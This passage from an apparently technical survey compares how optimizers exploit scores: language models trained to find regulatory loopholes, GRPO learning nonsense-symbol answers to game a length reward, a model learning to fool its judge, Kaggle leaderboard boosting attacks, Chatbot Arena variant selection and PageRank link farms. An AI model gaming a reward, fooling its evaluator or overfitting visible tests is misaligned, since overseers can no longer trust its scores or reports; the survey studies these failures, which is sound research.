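|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Best-of-n | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

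On the historical rules, reinforcement learning also had the highest precision. About 91% of its strategies matched a known loophole, compared with 84% for best-of-n and 79% for each of the other two methods. The recall figures are consistent with a total of 320 historical loopholes, ten per system, of which reinforcement learning would have found 196 and EvoPrompt 171.

Reinforcement learning built up this lead during the search. The first strategy it found in each system gave a recall of 44.4%, against 43.4% for EvoPrompt, and the first five gave 57.2%, against 50.3%. A single strategy can cover so much because it can combine several loopholes. One airline strategy found by reinforcement learning recommended hidden-city tickets, carry-on luggage only (because checked bags would travel on to the ticket's final stop) and keeping frequent flyer accounts off such bookings. It matched nine of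 the ten known loopholes in that system.

Liu and colleagues give no error bars for recall, but its noise can be estimated from one of their side experiments. They trained on three historical systems at six KL penalty strengths from zero to 0.5. Recall varied without a trend, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points within a system. If the other systems and methods are about as noisy, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 2 points over 32 systems and 3 points over 20. Random variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain either the lead of about 8 points on historical rules or the similar deficit on fictional ones, though a different selection of rule systems might change both.

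Reinforcement learning seems to have fallen behind on the fictional rules because the patches hampered the search and the weight updates did little to make up for it. Iterative prompting differs from best-of-n mainly in that it runs in rounds with patches. These differences lowered its result by 11 points on the historical rules and 10 on the fictional, but raised it by 2 on the synthetic. Reinforcement learning differs from iterative prompting mainly in its weight updates, which added 18 points on the historical rules, 5 on the synthetic and 1 on the fictional.

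Liu and colleagues argue instead that real regulations contain many interacting loopholes, while the weaknesses in each invented system cluster around a planted one, so little remains to be found after the first success. This could explain why the lead disappeared, but not why best-of-n beat reinforcement learning by more than 8 points.

The weight updates may also have improved Qwen's recall of the historical loopholes, which are publicly documented and so probably appeared often in its pre-training data. Liu and colleagues wrote the fictional rules to remove cues for such recall, and on those rules the updates added almost nothing.

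Best-of-n's recall was 44% on the synthetic rules and 61% on the fictional ones, although the two sets differ only in wording. This 17-point gap is about twice reinforcement learning's lead over EvoPrompt on the historical rules, so the ranking of the methods may depend on how a benchmark is worded.

Training on other rules changed the ranking again. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the historical rules alone and tested it on the invented ones. Its best checkpoint (a saved stage of training) scored more than 15 points higher than reinforcement learning run directly on the invented rules, and higher than every other method in the table. But that checkpoint was the best of several, and the model was trained with many more rollouts.

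### Feasibility, severity and survival under patches

Gemini also rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how feasible each strategy would be for a real person or company and how much harm it would do if someone carried it out. Liu and colleagues report these ratings for three of the methods, leaving out best-of-n.

| Rules and rating | EvoPrompt | Iterative prompting | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
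| Historical: feasibility | 1.91 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| Historical: severity | 2.95 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Synthetic: feasibility | 2.13 | 2.04 | 2.22 |
| Synthetic: severity | 2.35 | 1.89 | 1.90 |
| Fictional: feasibility | 1.62 | 1.72 | 1.86 |
| Fictional: severity | 2.76 | 1.66 | 1.67 |

EvoPrompt's strategies were the most severe on all three sets of rules. Liu and colleagues attribute this to invented details, such as procedures that the institution does not have. The historical ratings fit this explanation, since EvoPrompt's strategies there were far less feasible than the others. On the synthetic rules, however, its strategies were more severe than those of reinforcement learning and nearly as feasible, so invented details are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Recombination may also contribute, because a plan with two parents can take the most profitable step from each, whether or not anyone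 could carry out both.

Reinforcement learning, which updates the model's weights, found more loopholes than iterative prompting, but the loopholes from the two methods had almost identical severity ratings on every set of rules.

Gemini did not compare strategies with equal scores, so its ratings can't settle which method finds worse exploits.

To test how well the strategies withstand new rules, Liu and colleagues pooled the strategies from all the methods and closed the most common loophole in each of five rounds. Strategies from reinforcement learning survived markedly longer than EvoPrompt's. Closing a single loophole in isolation took about the same number of patches for both methods. Reinforcement learning may have done better in the pooled test because it was trained for it, with zero reward for any plan that violated a patch. EvoPrompt's published procedure scores plans under the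 current patches but has no step that adds new ones.

These results all depend on language models as judges. Human annotators agreed with Gemini on 93 of 100 decisions about whether a strategy matched a loophole. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning exploited the rules or only quirks in how Gemini simulated them. Liu and colleagues showed Qwen pairs of plans for the same prompt and asked which would score higher. Qwen was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, which they count as evidence against its having exploited only quirks. The test is weak, though, because a policy gradient reinforces whatever scored well, so a model can learn to exploit a quirk without being able to predict its scores.

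### Whether the methods found different loopholes

Liu and colleagues do not report how many loopholes both methods found, and the totals barely narrow it down. If reinforcement learning found 196 of 320 historical loopholes and EvoPrompt found 171, both methods found between 47 and 171 of the same ones. Their combined total could therefore be anywhere from 196, if EvoPrompt found nothing that reinforcement learning missed, to all 320. If each had found loopholes independently of the other, together they would have found 82%.

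Liu and colleagues report the share of each method's strategies that matched no known loophole, after removing near-duplicates. Reinforcement learning had the largest share on all three sets of rules. The gap was wide on the fictional rules, at 32.6% against 10.8% for EvoPrompt. But this measure compares strategies with known loopholes, not with those found by other methods, so two methods could have made the same new discoveries. An unmatched strategy may also not work, and Liu and colleagues warn that new strategies need to be checked for feasibility.

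Some evidence suggests that variety helps within a single run. Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks words other than the most probable one. On three historical systems, recall was 57% at a temperature of 0.3, 70% at the usual 1.0 and 80% at 1.5. With so few systems, only the difference between 0.3 and 1.5 is clearly larger than the noise.

### A reward for short answers

SocioHack's population search changes written plans. An evolution strategy changes a model's weights, which makes it a closer counterpart to a policy gradient. Qiu and colleagues used both to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer briefly. Each answer y was compared in length with a short reference answer s:

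score = −|length(y) − length(s)|.

The training set had only two questions. One was "Solve: 3 + 5 =", with the reference answer "8". The score does not depend on an answer's content, so any single character gets the same score as the correct "8".

Qiu and colleagues compared GRPO, a policy-gradient method, with an evolution strategy. Both methods generated 30 answers per question in each of 1,000 iterations, and each setting was run with four random seeds. GRPO sometimes learned to answer in nonsense symbols when it had no KL penalty or a weak one (β = 0.01). It did not do this at the two stronger penalties for which the paper gives results, 0.0167 and 0.0464. The evolution strategy had no KL penalty and never did this.

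The latest version of the study, from 2026, still doesn't report how many GRPO runs learned the exploit. No reported run of the evolution strategy found it, but there were few runs. If none of four runs finds an exploit, the true chance per run could still be as high as 60%, the upper end of the 95% interval. Across the two reported settings, none of eight runs found it, which lowers that limit to 37%.

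The two methods are also hard to compare at equal scores. Qiu and colleagues excluded runs with nonsense answers from GRPO's averages, so their finding that the evolution strategy scored about as well as GRPO applies only to runs without the exploit. They rescaled the score so that 1 means a perfect match in length and 0 means a difference of 2,000 characters. The evolution strategy's best average on eight test questions was 0.919, or answers about 160 characters too long. A model that always replied with a symbol or two would have scored close to 1. The evolution strategy had therefore not reached the highest possible score, and the exploit might have appeared with more optimization.

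### The narrow-exploit hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference, one about how an exploit first appears and one about whether it then spreads. GRPO picks each token partly at random, so it can produce a nonsense symbol by chance and then reinforce it. The evolution strategy's copies always choose their most probable token, so a nonsense symbol can appear only if a change in the weights makes it a copy's first choice.

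The second reason concerns averaging. An evolution strategy maximizes the average score of the noisy copies around its central weights θ,

J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)],

where ε is random noise and σ its scale. If an exploit works only for very particular weights, most of the copies around it lose it, and the average stays low. This is the narrow-exploit hypothesis.

A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a behaviour adds H to the score at its ideal weights, and that this gain falls off along a bell curve of width w in each of k directions in weight space. Averaging over the noise then leaves a gain at the peak of

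H · [w² / (w² + σ²)]^(k/2).

When k = 100, a behaviour ten times as wide as the noise keeps 61% of its gain. One as wide as the noise keeps less than a trillionth, so it would barely affect the search.

Averaging therefore removes narrow peaks, but it suppresses exploits only if they are narrower than intended solutions, which they need not be. Averaging would have favoured the spinning robots that Lehman and colleagues describe, because so many controllers produce spinning. An evolution strategy also found the Q*bert bug, which is another reason not to rely on averaging to prevent exploits.

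*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) offers some theoretical support for the hypothesis. Suppose two nearly identical responses get very different scores. If the true value of a response can't change that abruptly, at least one score must be wrong. A sharp peak in the score contains many such pairs, so the score is less accurate there than in a flat region. The proof assumes that responses vary continuously, as the angle of a robot's joint does, but text doesn't. It also allows for flat regions where the score is wrong throughout.

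Their experiments did use text. They added a penalty on the squared length of the gradient to ordinary policy-gradient training, which steers the model towards flat regions. In one experiment, they trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, with a larger one that could see the correct answers as the judge. Without the penalty, the small model learned to fool the judge, and its true reward collapsed as the gradient grew. This did not happen with the penalty, which also worked better than a KL penalty across a range of tasks.

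This result supports a link between exploits and sharp peaks in language models. Ackermann and colleagues trained a single policy by policy gradient, so the result also shows that a search can benefit from this link without a population. If the hypothesis is right, the evolution strategy's advantage comes from its bias toward flat regions, which other methods can share.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation still lacks direct evidence. One test would be to add the same noise to the weights of two models, one that has learned the nonsense answers and one that gives short, correct ones, and see which loses its score sooner. Another would be to run GRPO and the evolution strategy with the same rule for choosing tokens, which would separate the effect of averaging from that of random sampling.

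### Side effects that the score does not measure

Later comparisons cast doubt on some of the evolution strategy's other advantages, though they measured accuracy and side effects rather than exploits. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran Qiu and colleagues' code on two smaller models and four sets of mathematics and reasoning problems. GRPO was more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons, by about 4 percentage points or less in six and by 22 in one. Qiu and colleagues had found the evolution strategy more accurate for all seven models they tested on one of those sets. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO code, the settings or the evaluation may explain the discrepancy.

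They also tested whether a model kept its earlier abilities. The evolution strategy made nearly all its gains on the new task in about 200 iterations. With further training, its accuracy on an older test of common sense fell by about 10% from its peak, while accuracy under GRPO stayed stable. This loss is not an exploit, because it doesn't raise the score, but the designers presumably wanted the model to keep its earlier abilities. A search that avoids an exploit can therefore still do badly on the true objective.

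Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in succession and explain where such losses can come from. Most random changes to the weights have little effect on the task, so the evolution strategy neither seeks nor avoids them, and they pile up as a random walk. The distance from the starting weights then grows as

α √(dT/N),

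where α is the step size, d the number of weights, T the number of steps and N the number of copies. With their values (α = 0.00075, T = 100 and N = 30), the formula gives 87, and the measured distance after the first task was also 87. GRPO had moved a distance of 1.

This drift changed the model's behaviour on tasks it was not being trained on. Training on mathematics, for example, moved its answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats of KL divergence under the evolution strategy and 0.01 under GRPO. On the first task, the evolution strategy had the lower KL divergence, as in Qiu and colleagues' study, but Hoy and colleagues conclude that this advantage does not hold everywhere.

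They also tested mixtures of the two methods' final weights. On these tasks, accuracy stayed about as high as with the unmixed weights, or rose higher, so the two solutions lie in one connected region of good performance despite large differences in their weights. Qiu and colleagues had suggested instead that the evolution strategy finds distinctly different kinds of solutions. The result may not hold for a model that has learned an exploit.

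Qiu and colleagues' 2026 conference poster still lists less reward hacking among the advantages of evolution strategies. It also proposes using an evolution strategy to explore and reinforcement learning to refine what it finds. The evolution strategy's averaging might keep narrow exploits out of the first stage, or the policy gradient might amplify any exploit found during exploration.

### Separately built optimizers

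Both studies compare ways of searching, and neither uses a population of separately built optimizers. EvoPrompt's plans all descend from one model's output, and the evolution strategy is a single optimizer. The studies therefore don't show what a larger or more diverse group of optimizers would find.

SocioHack contains part of such a test. Liu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with four other open models, two from the Qwen family and two from the Gemma family. On the historical rules, these found between 46% and 52% of the known loopholes. With the original model, that makes five optimizers trained on the same scores in separate runs. Liu and colleagues report each model's recall but not the share of known loopholes that at least one of the five found. That share would be 61% if the other four found only loopholes that the original model also found, and about 97% if the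 models' discoveries were statistically independent.

Five models together write 300 plans per system, so an equal-budget comparison requires one model that writes all 300. When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five historical systems, the number of distinct loopholes kept growing until the end, reaching between 12 and 65 per system, although most of the best scores came early. By the end, the runs had found between 30% and 80% of the known loopholes.

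Researchers already measure coverage this way for correct answers. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares models trained by evolution strategies and by reinforcement learning on the share of mathematics problems they solve at least once in k attempts. Researchers could make the same count for exploits, comparing k attempts from one model with k attempts divided among several.

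## Kaggle leaderboards and overfitting by thousands of contestants

Kaggle competitions have many separately built optimizers pursuing one score, which both of these studies lacked. In a typical competition, contestants receive a training set with the correct answers (labels) and a test set without them. They build models and submit predictions of the missing labels. Kaggle randomly splits the test set into a public and a private part and does not tell contestants which examples belong to which. During the competition, a public leaderboard ranks contestants by their results on the public part. After the deadline, Kaggle reveals their results on the private part, which decide who wins.

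The score here is a model's result on the public part of the test data, and the true objective is a model that predicts well on new data. A better model improves on both the public and private parts, but a model can also overfit, improving on the public part alone by matching chance features of its examples. Contestants get no feedback from the private part until the end, so the gap between a submission's public and private results estimates how much it has overfitted. For this reason, *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends that organizers base the final ranking only on examples that never contributed to a reported score.

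### What contestants can gain from earlier scores

Suppose every label is yes or no, n labels are public, and contestants know nothing and guess at random. Their true accuracy is 50%, and their public scores vary around that with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). If they fix k guesses in advance, this is best-of-n selection again, and the top score exceeds the true accuracy by at most about

√(2 ln k) · 1/(2√n) = √(ln k / 2n).

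On a test set of n = 10,000 binary labels, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The best of 1,000 random submissions is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean of 50%, so it scores about 51.6%.

Blum and Hardt showed in *The Ladder* (2015) that a contestant can gain far more by using the scores of earlier submissions. Their boosting attack doesn't require looking at the data. The contestant submits k random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and builds the final submission by taking a majority vote of the kept guesses for each label.

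The attack works slightly better if the contestant reverses every answer in the guesses that score below 50% instead of discarding them, which turns a score of 49% into 51%. All 1,000 guesses then score at least 50%, and their average is 50.4%, or 0.8 standard deviations above 50%. On average, about 504 of the 1,000 votes on any one public label are correct, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is right if more than 500 votes are correct, which happens about 60% of the time, so the combined vote scores about 60% on the public part. On the private part it is right half the time, because the public scores contain no information about the private labels.

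The inflation is about √(k/n)/π as long as it is small. Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring guesses, so it uses only half the votes and reaches about 57%.

| Random guesses on 10,000 public labels | Best single guess | Combined vote | Combined vote on private labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 79% | 50% |

The top score depends on how the guesses are divided among contestants. A thousand contestants with one guess each would produce a top score of 51.6%. If a hundred contestants made ten guesses each and combined only their own, most would end near 51% and the best near 52%. One contestant with all thousand guesses would reach 60%. Under the coverage formula, dividing a fixed number of attempts among optimizers was better, but the formula left out adaptivity. Overfitting to a finite test set depends on adaptivity,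 so a single optimizer that sees all the scores can do it best. A crowd could match it by publishing every guess with its score, since anyone could then combine them.

Rounding the scores does little to stop the attack. Kaggle reported them to five decimal places, but the attack still works with errors of up to about 1/√n, which is one percentage point in this example.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard called the Ladder that reveals less. If a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, the Ladder shows the new score. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again, so the contestant can't tell a slightly lucky guess from an unlucky one.

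In the practical version, the margin is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between the two submissions' errors. For random guesses on 10,000 labels, the margin is about 0.7 points. The best of 1,000 guesses scores only about 51.6%, so the displayed score would rise just a few times, leaving the contestant only a few useful guesses to combine. Each rise makes another less likely by a constant factor, so the number of rises grows only with the logarithm of k. The attack's inflation therefore falls from the order of √(k/n) to that of √(log k / n), about the same as for guesses fixed in advance.

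Blum and Hardt proved a weaker guarantee that holds for any strategy contestants use. The error in the best displayed score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). They also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n).

The Ladder would have harmed honest contestants little in the one real competition where Blum and Hardt tried it. When they used it to rescore 1,785 submissions by 200 teams that had predicted the quality of photographs, only a few teams in the top ten changed places. However, giving each team its own Ladder assumes that nobody enters under several accounts, because every new account would receive its own feedback. Blum and Hardt also describe a stricter version that attaches a Ladder to each rank instead of each team.

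Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, found a weakness when the test set is small. Contestants can still learn from every rise in the displayed score that their latest submission fits the public examples unusually well. In the attack, the contestant's task is to predict a number from a long list of measured features. The contestant first submits one model per feature and notes which feature caused the last rise. In the next round, the contestant combines that feature with each of the others in turn and again keeps the one that caused the last rise. Later rounds repeat this process.

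They tested the attack on simulated data with 120 examples, about 40 of them public, and 1,000 features unrelated to the answer. After ten rounds, the model's squared error was about 0.4 on the public part, where 1 is the error of always predicting the average, and would be expected to stay near 1 on the private part. The attack takes almost 10,000 submissions, so a limit on submissions would also stop it. Blum and Hardt's guarantee offers little protection with so few examples, because its error term, (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), is about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 for n = 40 examples and k = 10,000 submissions.

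LadderBoot, a remedy from Chaibub Neto and colleagues, makes the displayed score less exact. It repeatedly samples the public examples at random, with replacement, and displays the average result, so contestants can't easily identify features that helped only slightly.

### Overfitting in real competitions

These attacks show that contestants could overfit. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), a founding paper of the field that studies such feedback, cited Kaggle as clear evidence that contestants do overfit when they reuse a test set. That evidence was mostly reports about individual competitions.

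Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They compared the public and private scores of every submission, then repeated the comparison for the top 10% by public score, where overfitting should be worst. For the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, they also calculated how often randomly splitting a submission's mistakes between the two test sets would produce a gap as large as the real one.

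The Kaggle competitions studied showed little overfitting. The accuracy competition with the most submissions, on predicting voting outcomes, had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public examples. Public and private accuracy were almost equal, even among the top 10% of submissions. If one contestant had submitted 35,247 sets of random yes-or-no guesses and combined them by the boosting attack, the public accuracy would have exceeded the true accuracy by about 12 points. In a competition run by the insurer Allstate, the top submissions' public accuracy was about one point higher than their private accuracy. In another large competition, on speech recognition, the top submissions did slightly better on the private examples than on the public ones.

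Some overfitting probably occurred. In most of the four largest accuracy competitions, large gaps between public and private scores were more common than random splits would produce. They were most common among the top 10% and least common among teams' first submissions, as expected if contestants had adapted to the public scores. But with very large test sets, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The calculation also did not account for the same random split helping or hurting similar submissions together.

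Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had much larger average gaps. One of the five had not split its test data randomly into public and private parts. The other four had small test sets. One had 90 public examples, another had 100 private examples, a third had 209 private examples, and the fourth had about 4,000 examples recorded from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, though they say that a reliable recommendation needs broader research.

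The earlier reports of overfitting may reflect changes in rank, which contestants often notice but which can be large even without overfitting. When hundreds of teams have nearly equal scores, small random differences between the public and private parts of the test set are enough to move a team many places.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) extended the comparison to 15 years of competitions. On average, a contestant's public and private results differed by 5% to 10% of the range of public scores. If public scores ran from 50% to 90%, this would be 2 to 4 percentage points. The figure counts gaps in both directions, so it includes noise as well as overfitting. The worst submissions can also widen the range, which makes the gap look smaller.

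Their most extreme cases also had unusual test sets. A competition on classifying brain tumours had only about 310 samples, and its results were hardly distinguishable from guessing. In one run by the trading firm Optiver, the private scores were based on real stock prices from after submissions had closed. Public scores became nearly perfect, while private scores improved only slightly.

In the M5 competition, contestants forecast Walmart's sales for one public and one later private period. Many top teams improved their public scores by multiplying their forecasts by a factor such as 1.02 or 1.05. They assumed that sales would rise in June, as in previous years, but the expected rise did not come in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 fell far down the ranking, and others that had avoided the multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. Even a huge number of public examples would not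 have exposed the problem, because they all came from the earlier month.

Experiments on tuning, in which researchers try many training settings and keep the best, also find little overfitting. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 random settings and compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. On two image benchmarks, both methods gave the same test accuracy in 41% and 48% of runs, almost always because they had picked the same setting. The rankings of different models hardly changed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) similarly reports no harmful effect in about 60% of searches. Fregonara and colleagues chose all their settings at random, without using earlier results, so their experiment confirms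 that selecting among a few dozen attempts does little harm but does not test adaptive attacks.

### Why contestants overfit so little

Limits on submissions may be one reason Kaggle leaderboards show so little overfitting. Blum and Hardt describe them as Kaggle's main defence. Under the formula for the boosting attack, a team with 300 submissions could inflate its score by about 5.5 points on 10,000 public examples, but only by about 1 point on 250,000. Roelofs and colleagues doubt that such limits make results more reliable, since they found so little overfitting. But Kaggle restricts submissions, so its data can't show how much overfitting would occur without limits.

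Contestants' models may also be too similar to overfit in many different ways. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

Similar models benefit from the same lucky examples, so luck has less effect on the difference between their scores. Suppose two models each have a true accuracy of 75.6%, the average in the study, and are tested on 50,000 images. If their mistakes were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.27 points. If they were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, it would be 0.17 points. Selecting the best of many such models therefore adds less error, and the same holds for errors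 that all training runs share.

Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could test before any score was likely to be off by more than a point. Standard theory allows about 257,000 models if they are fixed in advance. Accounting for the similarity between models raised that number about fourfold. For adaptively chosen models, they proved a comparable benefit only under further assumptions about how similar the possible models are.

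Their data come from ImageNet, and Kaggle contestants use a wider range of methods. But Roelofs and colleagues suspect that many contestants rely on the same software libraries. Blum and Hardt also saw signs of similarity in the photo competition. When they split the private data in new ways, the scores of the top 50 submissions tended to rise or fall together. A more diverse group of contestants might find more kinds of exploits and overfit more to the test set.

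The type of task also affects how easily contestants can overfit a leaderboard. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives theoretical reasons why overfitting is harder when each example has many possible labels instead of two.

Most contestants probably don't try to attack the leaderboard. Blum and Hardt point out that a contestant who only checks whether each new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder's rule, even if the leaderboard reveals more. The prize depends on the private result, so an inflated public score doesn't win it. Chaibub Neto and colleagues mention that a contestant might still attack the leaderboard to discourage rivals, or to work out the public labels and train on them.

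Automated optimizers may overfit more than human contestants do. Hu and Tang's language models overfitted heavily to the few questions used to select their instructions, and many of the scheduling and packing programs in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* improved only on the visible test cases. Both searches used far smaller visible tests than most of the competitions that Roelofs and colleagues studied, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the optimizers. The low overfitting among human contestants is weak evidence of how much agents would overfit if many of them entered a competition.

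### Data leaks

Comparing public and private scores does not reveal exploits that work on both parts of the test set. The most important kind is a data leak, which lets contestants learn the test labels from another source, such as a website or a pattern in the file names. A model that uses a leak scores well on both parts but performs poorly on new examples without the leak.

In January 2020, Kaggle disqualified the winner of a $10,000 competition meant to help shelter animals find homes. According to Slashdot's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the winning team had scraped test data from a pet adoption website and concealed this in its entry. The stolen answers also covered the private examples, so the private leaderboard did not stop the team.

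The number of contestants matters more for leaks than for statistical overfitting, because only one team has to notice a leak. Unlike the boosting attack, noticing a leak does not require combining the scores of many earlier submissions.

How far a leak spreads depends on whether the team that finds it shares it. The winners of the pet competition kept theirs secret, which protected their advantage and kept the exploit from spreading. But leaks can spread quickly on Kaggle, because contestants discuss competitions in forums and publish notebooks, which combine code and explanations and which other users can copy. Bönisch and Losaria's data include about 5.9 million versions of public notebooks. Once someone publishes a leak in a forum or notebook, contestants who would never have found it can use it, much as agents in Vaid's experiment cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Publication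 also makes the leak visible to the organizers, who may then remove it or change the data.

Roelofs and colleagues' finding concerns only exploits that fail on the private part of the test set. Leaks raise both the public and private scores, so the finding does not show that exploits of every kind are rare on Kaggle.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models. Visitors enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a rating for each model. Unlike a Kaggle competition, Chatbot Arena has no private ranking that later decides the winner, so the incentive is to get a high public rating.

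*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena and publish only one. Meta tested 27 before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories. Some of the researchers had entered Cohere's models on the site.

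To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. They received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a 95% interval of about ±20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable. With that much uncertainty, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, a difference that may reflect both luck and quality.

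The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's organizers object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation between variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a separate reply, reports a negligible gain from testing 50 identical variants. The two sides are partly measuring different things. The gain from identical variants is pure luck and shrinks as each one receives more votes. The gain from different variants also depends on how much they really differ, and more votes do not remove that part.

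The organizers also say that they publish only the score of the model that a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison replies that companies can still test dozens of models, pick the one with the highest score and quietly withdraw the rest. If the published rating comes mainly from votes cast after the company picked the model, the luck averages out, as it did when Hu and Tang used fresh questions. But the company has still picked the model that Arena visitors like best, which may not be the most useful one.

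Companies can also train on what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of Arena data and other data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. New votes would not correct for this advantage, because new visitors would probably ask similar questions and prefer similar answers.

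## Search engine spam and competition for one ranking

Web publishers compete for a public ranking, as companies do on Chatbot Arena, but there are far more publishers than companies. The score is a page's position in a search engine's results, and the true objective is for people to find useful pages. Publishers whose pages rank higher earn more from sales, advertising or commissions.

In a training run, one update changes every later rollout, whereas web publishers each decide separately what to change and can read the pages that rank above their own. The search engine's operator also adjusts the ranking function when it notices an exploit.

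### PageRank and the link farm

Early search engines ranked pages largely by their words, so publishers repeated likely search terms, a trick known as keyword stuffing. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) traces the trick to the way these engines matched words. PageRank, the method that made Google's results better than its rivals', instead counts a link to a page as a recommendation of that page.

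PageRank imagines a person who follows a random link on the current page with probability c, usually about 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page among all N pages on the web. The score of page j is

p(j) = c · Σ p(i)/out(i) + (1 − c)/N,

where the sum covers the pages i that link to j, and out(i) is the number of links on page i.

The random jumps give every page a score of at least (1 − c)/N, even if nobody links to it. A link farm collects these small amounts. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) analysed a farm in which k boosting pages link to one target page, and the target links back to them. The spammer may also have planted links on pages outside the farm, such as an unmoderated bulletin board, and these add an amount λ of PageRank.

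Together, the boosting pages receive k(1 − c)/N from random jumps and cp₀ from the target, whose score is p₀. They pass on a share c of their total, so

p₀ = cλ + c[k(1 − c)/N + cp₀] + (1 − c)/N.

Solving for p₀ gives Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's formula,

p₀ = 1/(1 − c²) · [cλ + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N].

The factor 1/(1 − c²), about 3.6 when c is 0.85, comes from the target's links back to the boosting pages, which return a share c² of its score to it after two steps. With 1,000 boosting pages and no outside links, the target would score 128/N without the links back and 460/N with them. A page with no incoming links scores 0.15/N. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score.

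### Why spammers pool their farms

Suppose two spammers each own 1,000 boosting pages. If all 2,000 pages link to both targets, neither spammer gains anything. Both gain if the two targets link only to each other and drop their links to the boosting pages. With k boosting pages in one farm and m in the other, the first target then scores

p₀ = (ck + c²m)/((1 + c)N) + 1/N.

For equal farms, this is 1 + c times the target's score in a separate farm, so each target rises from 460/N to 851/N. In a separate farm, the target's score returns to it only through the boosting pages, which hold part of it, and that part doesn't help the spammer. In the alliance, the other target holds that part instead. A single spammer who used all 2,000 boosting pages for one target would reach 919/N, so each partner gets 93% of the score that owning both farms would give.

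Larger alliances can help small farms even more. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina considered ten farms with 1,000 to 10,000 boosting pages. If every target links to all the others, then by their formulas the smallest farm's target rises from 460/N to about 4,150/N, and the largest farm's from 4,600/N to 5,200/N. If the targets form a ring instead, each linking only to the next, the largest farm's target drops to about 4,300/N, so its owner would do better to leave or to charge the others for staying.

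These spammers have all found the same exploit, so their alliance doesn't add to the set of exploits found. But by combining their link farms, they can inflate their scores further than any of them could alone.

Widespread use also made the exploit easier to detect. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that spammers were already using all the structures they analysed. Software generated many of the large link farms, so suspiciously many pages had exactly the same number of links. More sophisticated spammers built irregular farms, which were harder to find. Another detection method recalculates PageRank with random jumps only to pages known to be legitimate, and flags sites that lose most of their score. In the August 2003 index of the search engine AltaVista, it flagged about 25,000 of 31 million sites, and roughly 95% of the flagged sites were targets of large link farms.

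### Two decades of exploits and repairs

Publishers could also buy links from real websites. According to Google (2007), its guidelines advised against link schemes by February 2003, and it introduced a way to report paid links in April 2007. By October, it was lowering the PageRank it displayed for sites that sold links. Google also described a case with potentially serious consequences, in which people wrote paid posts about a brain tumour treatment they had not heard of before.

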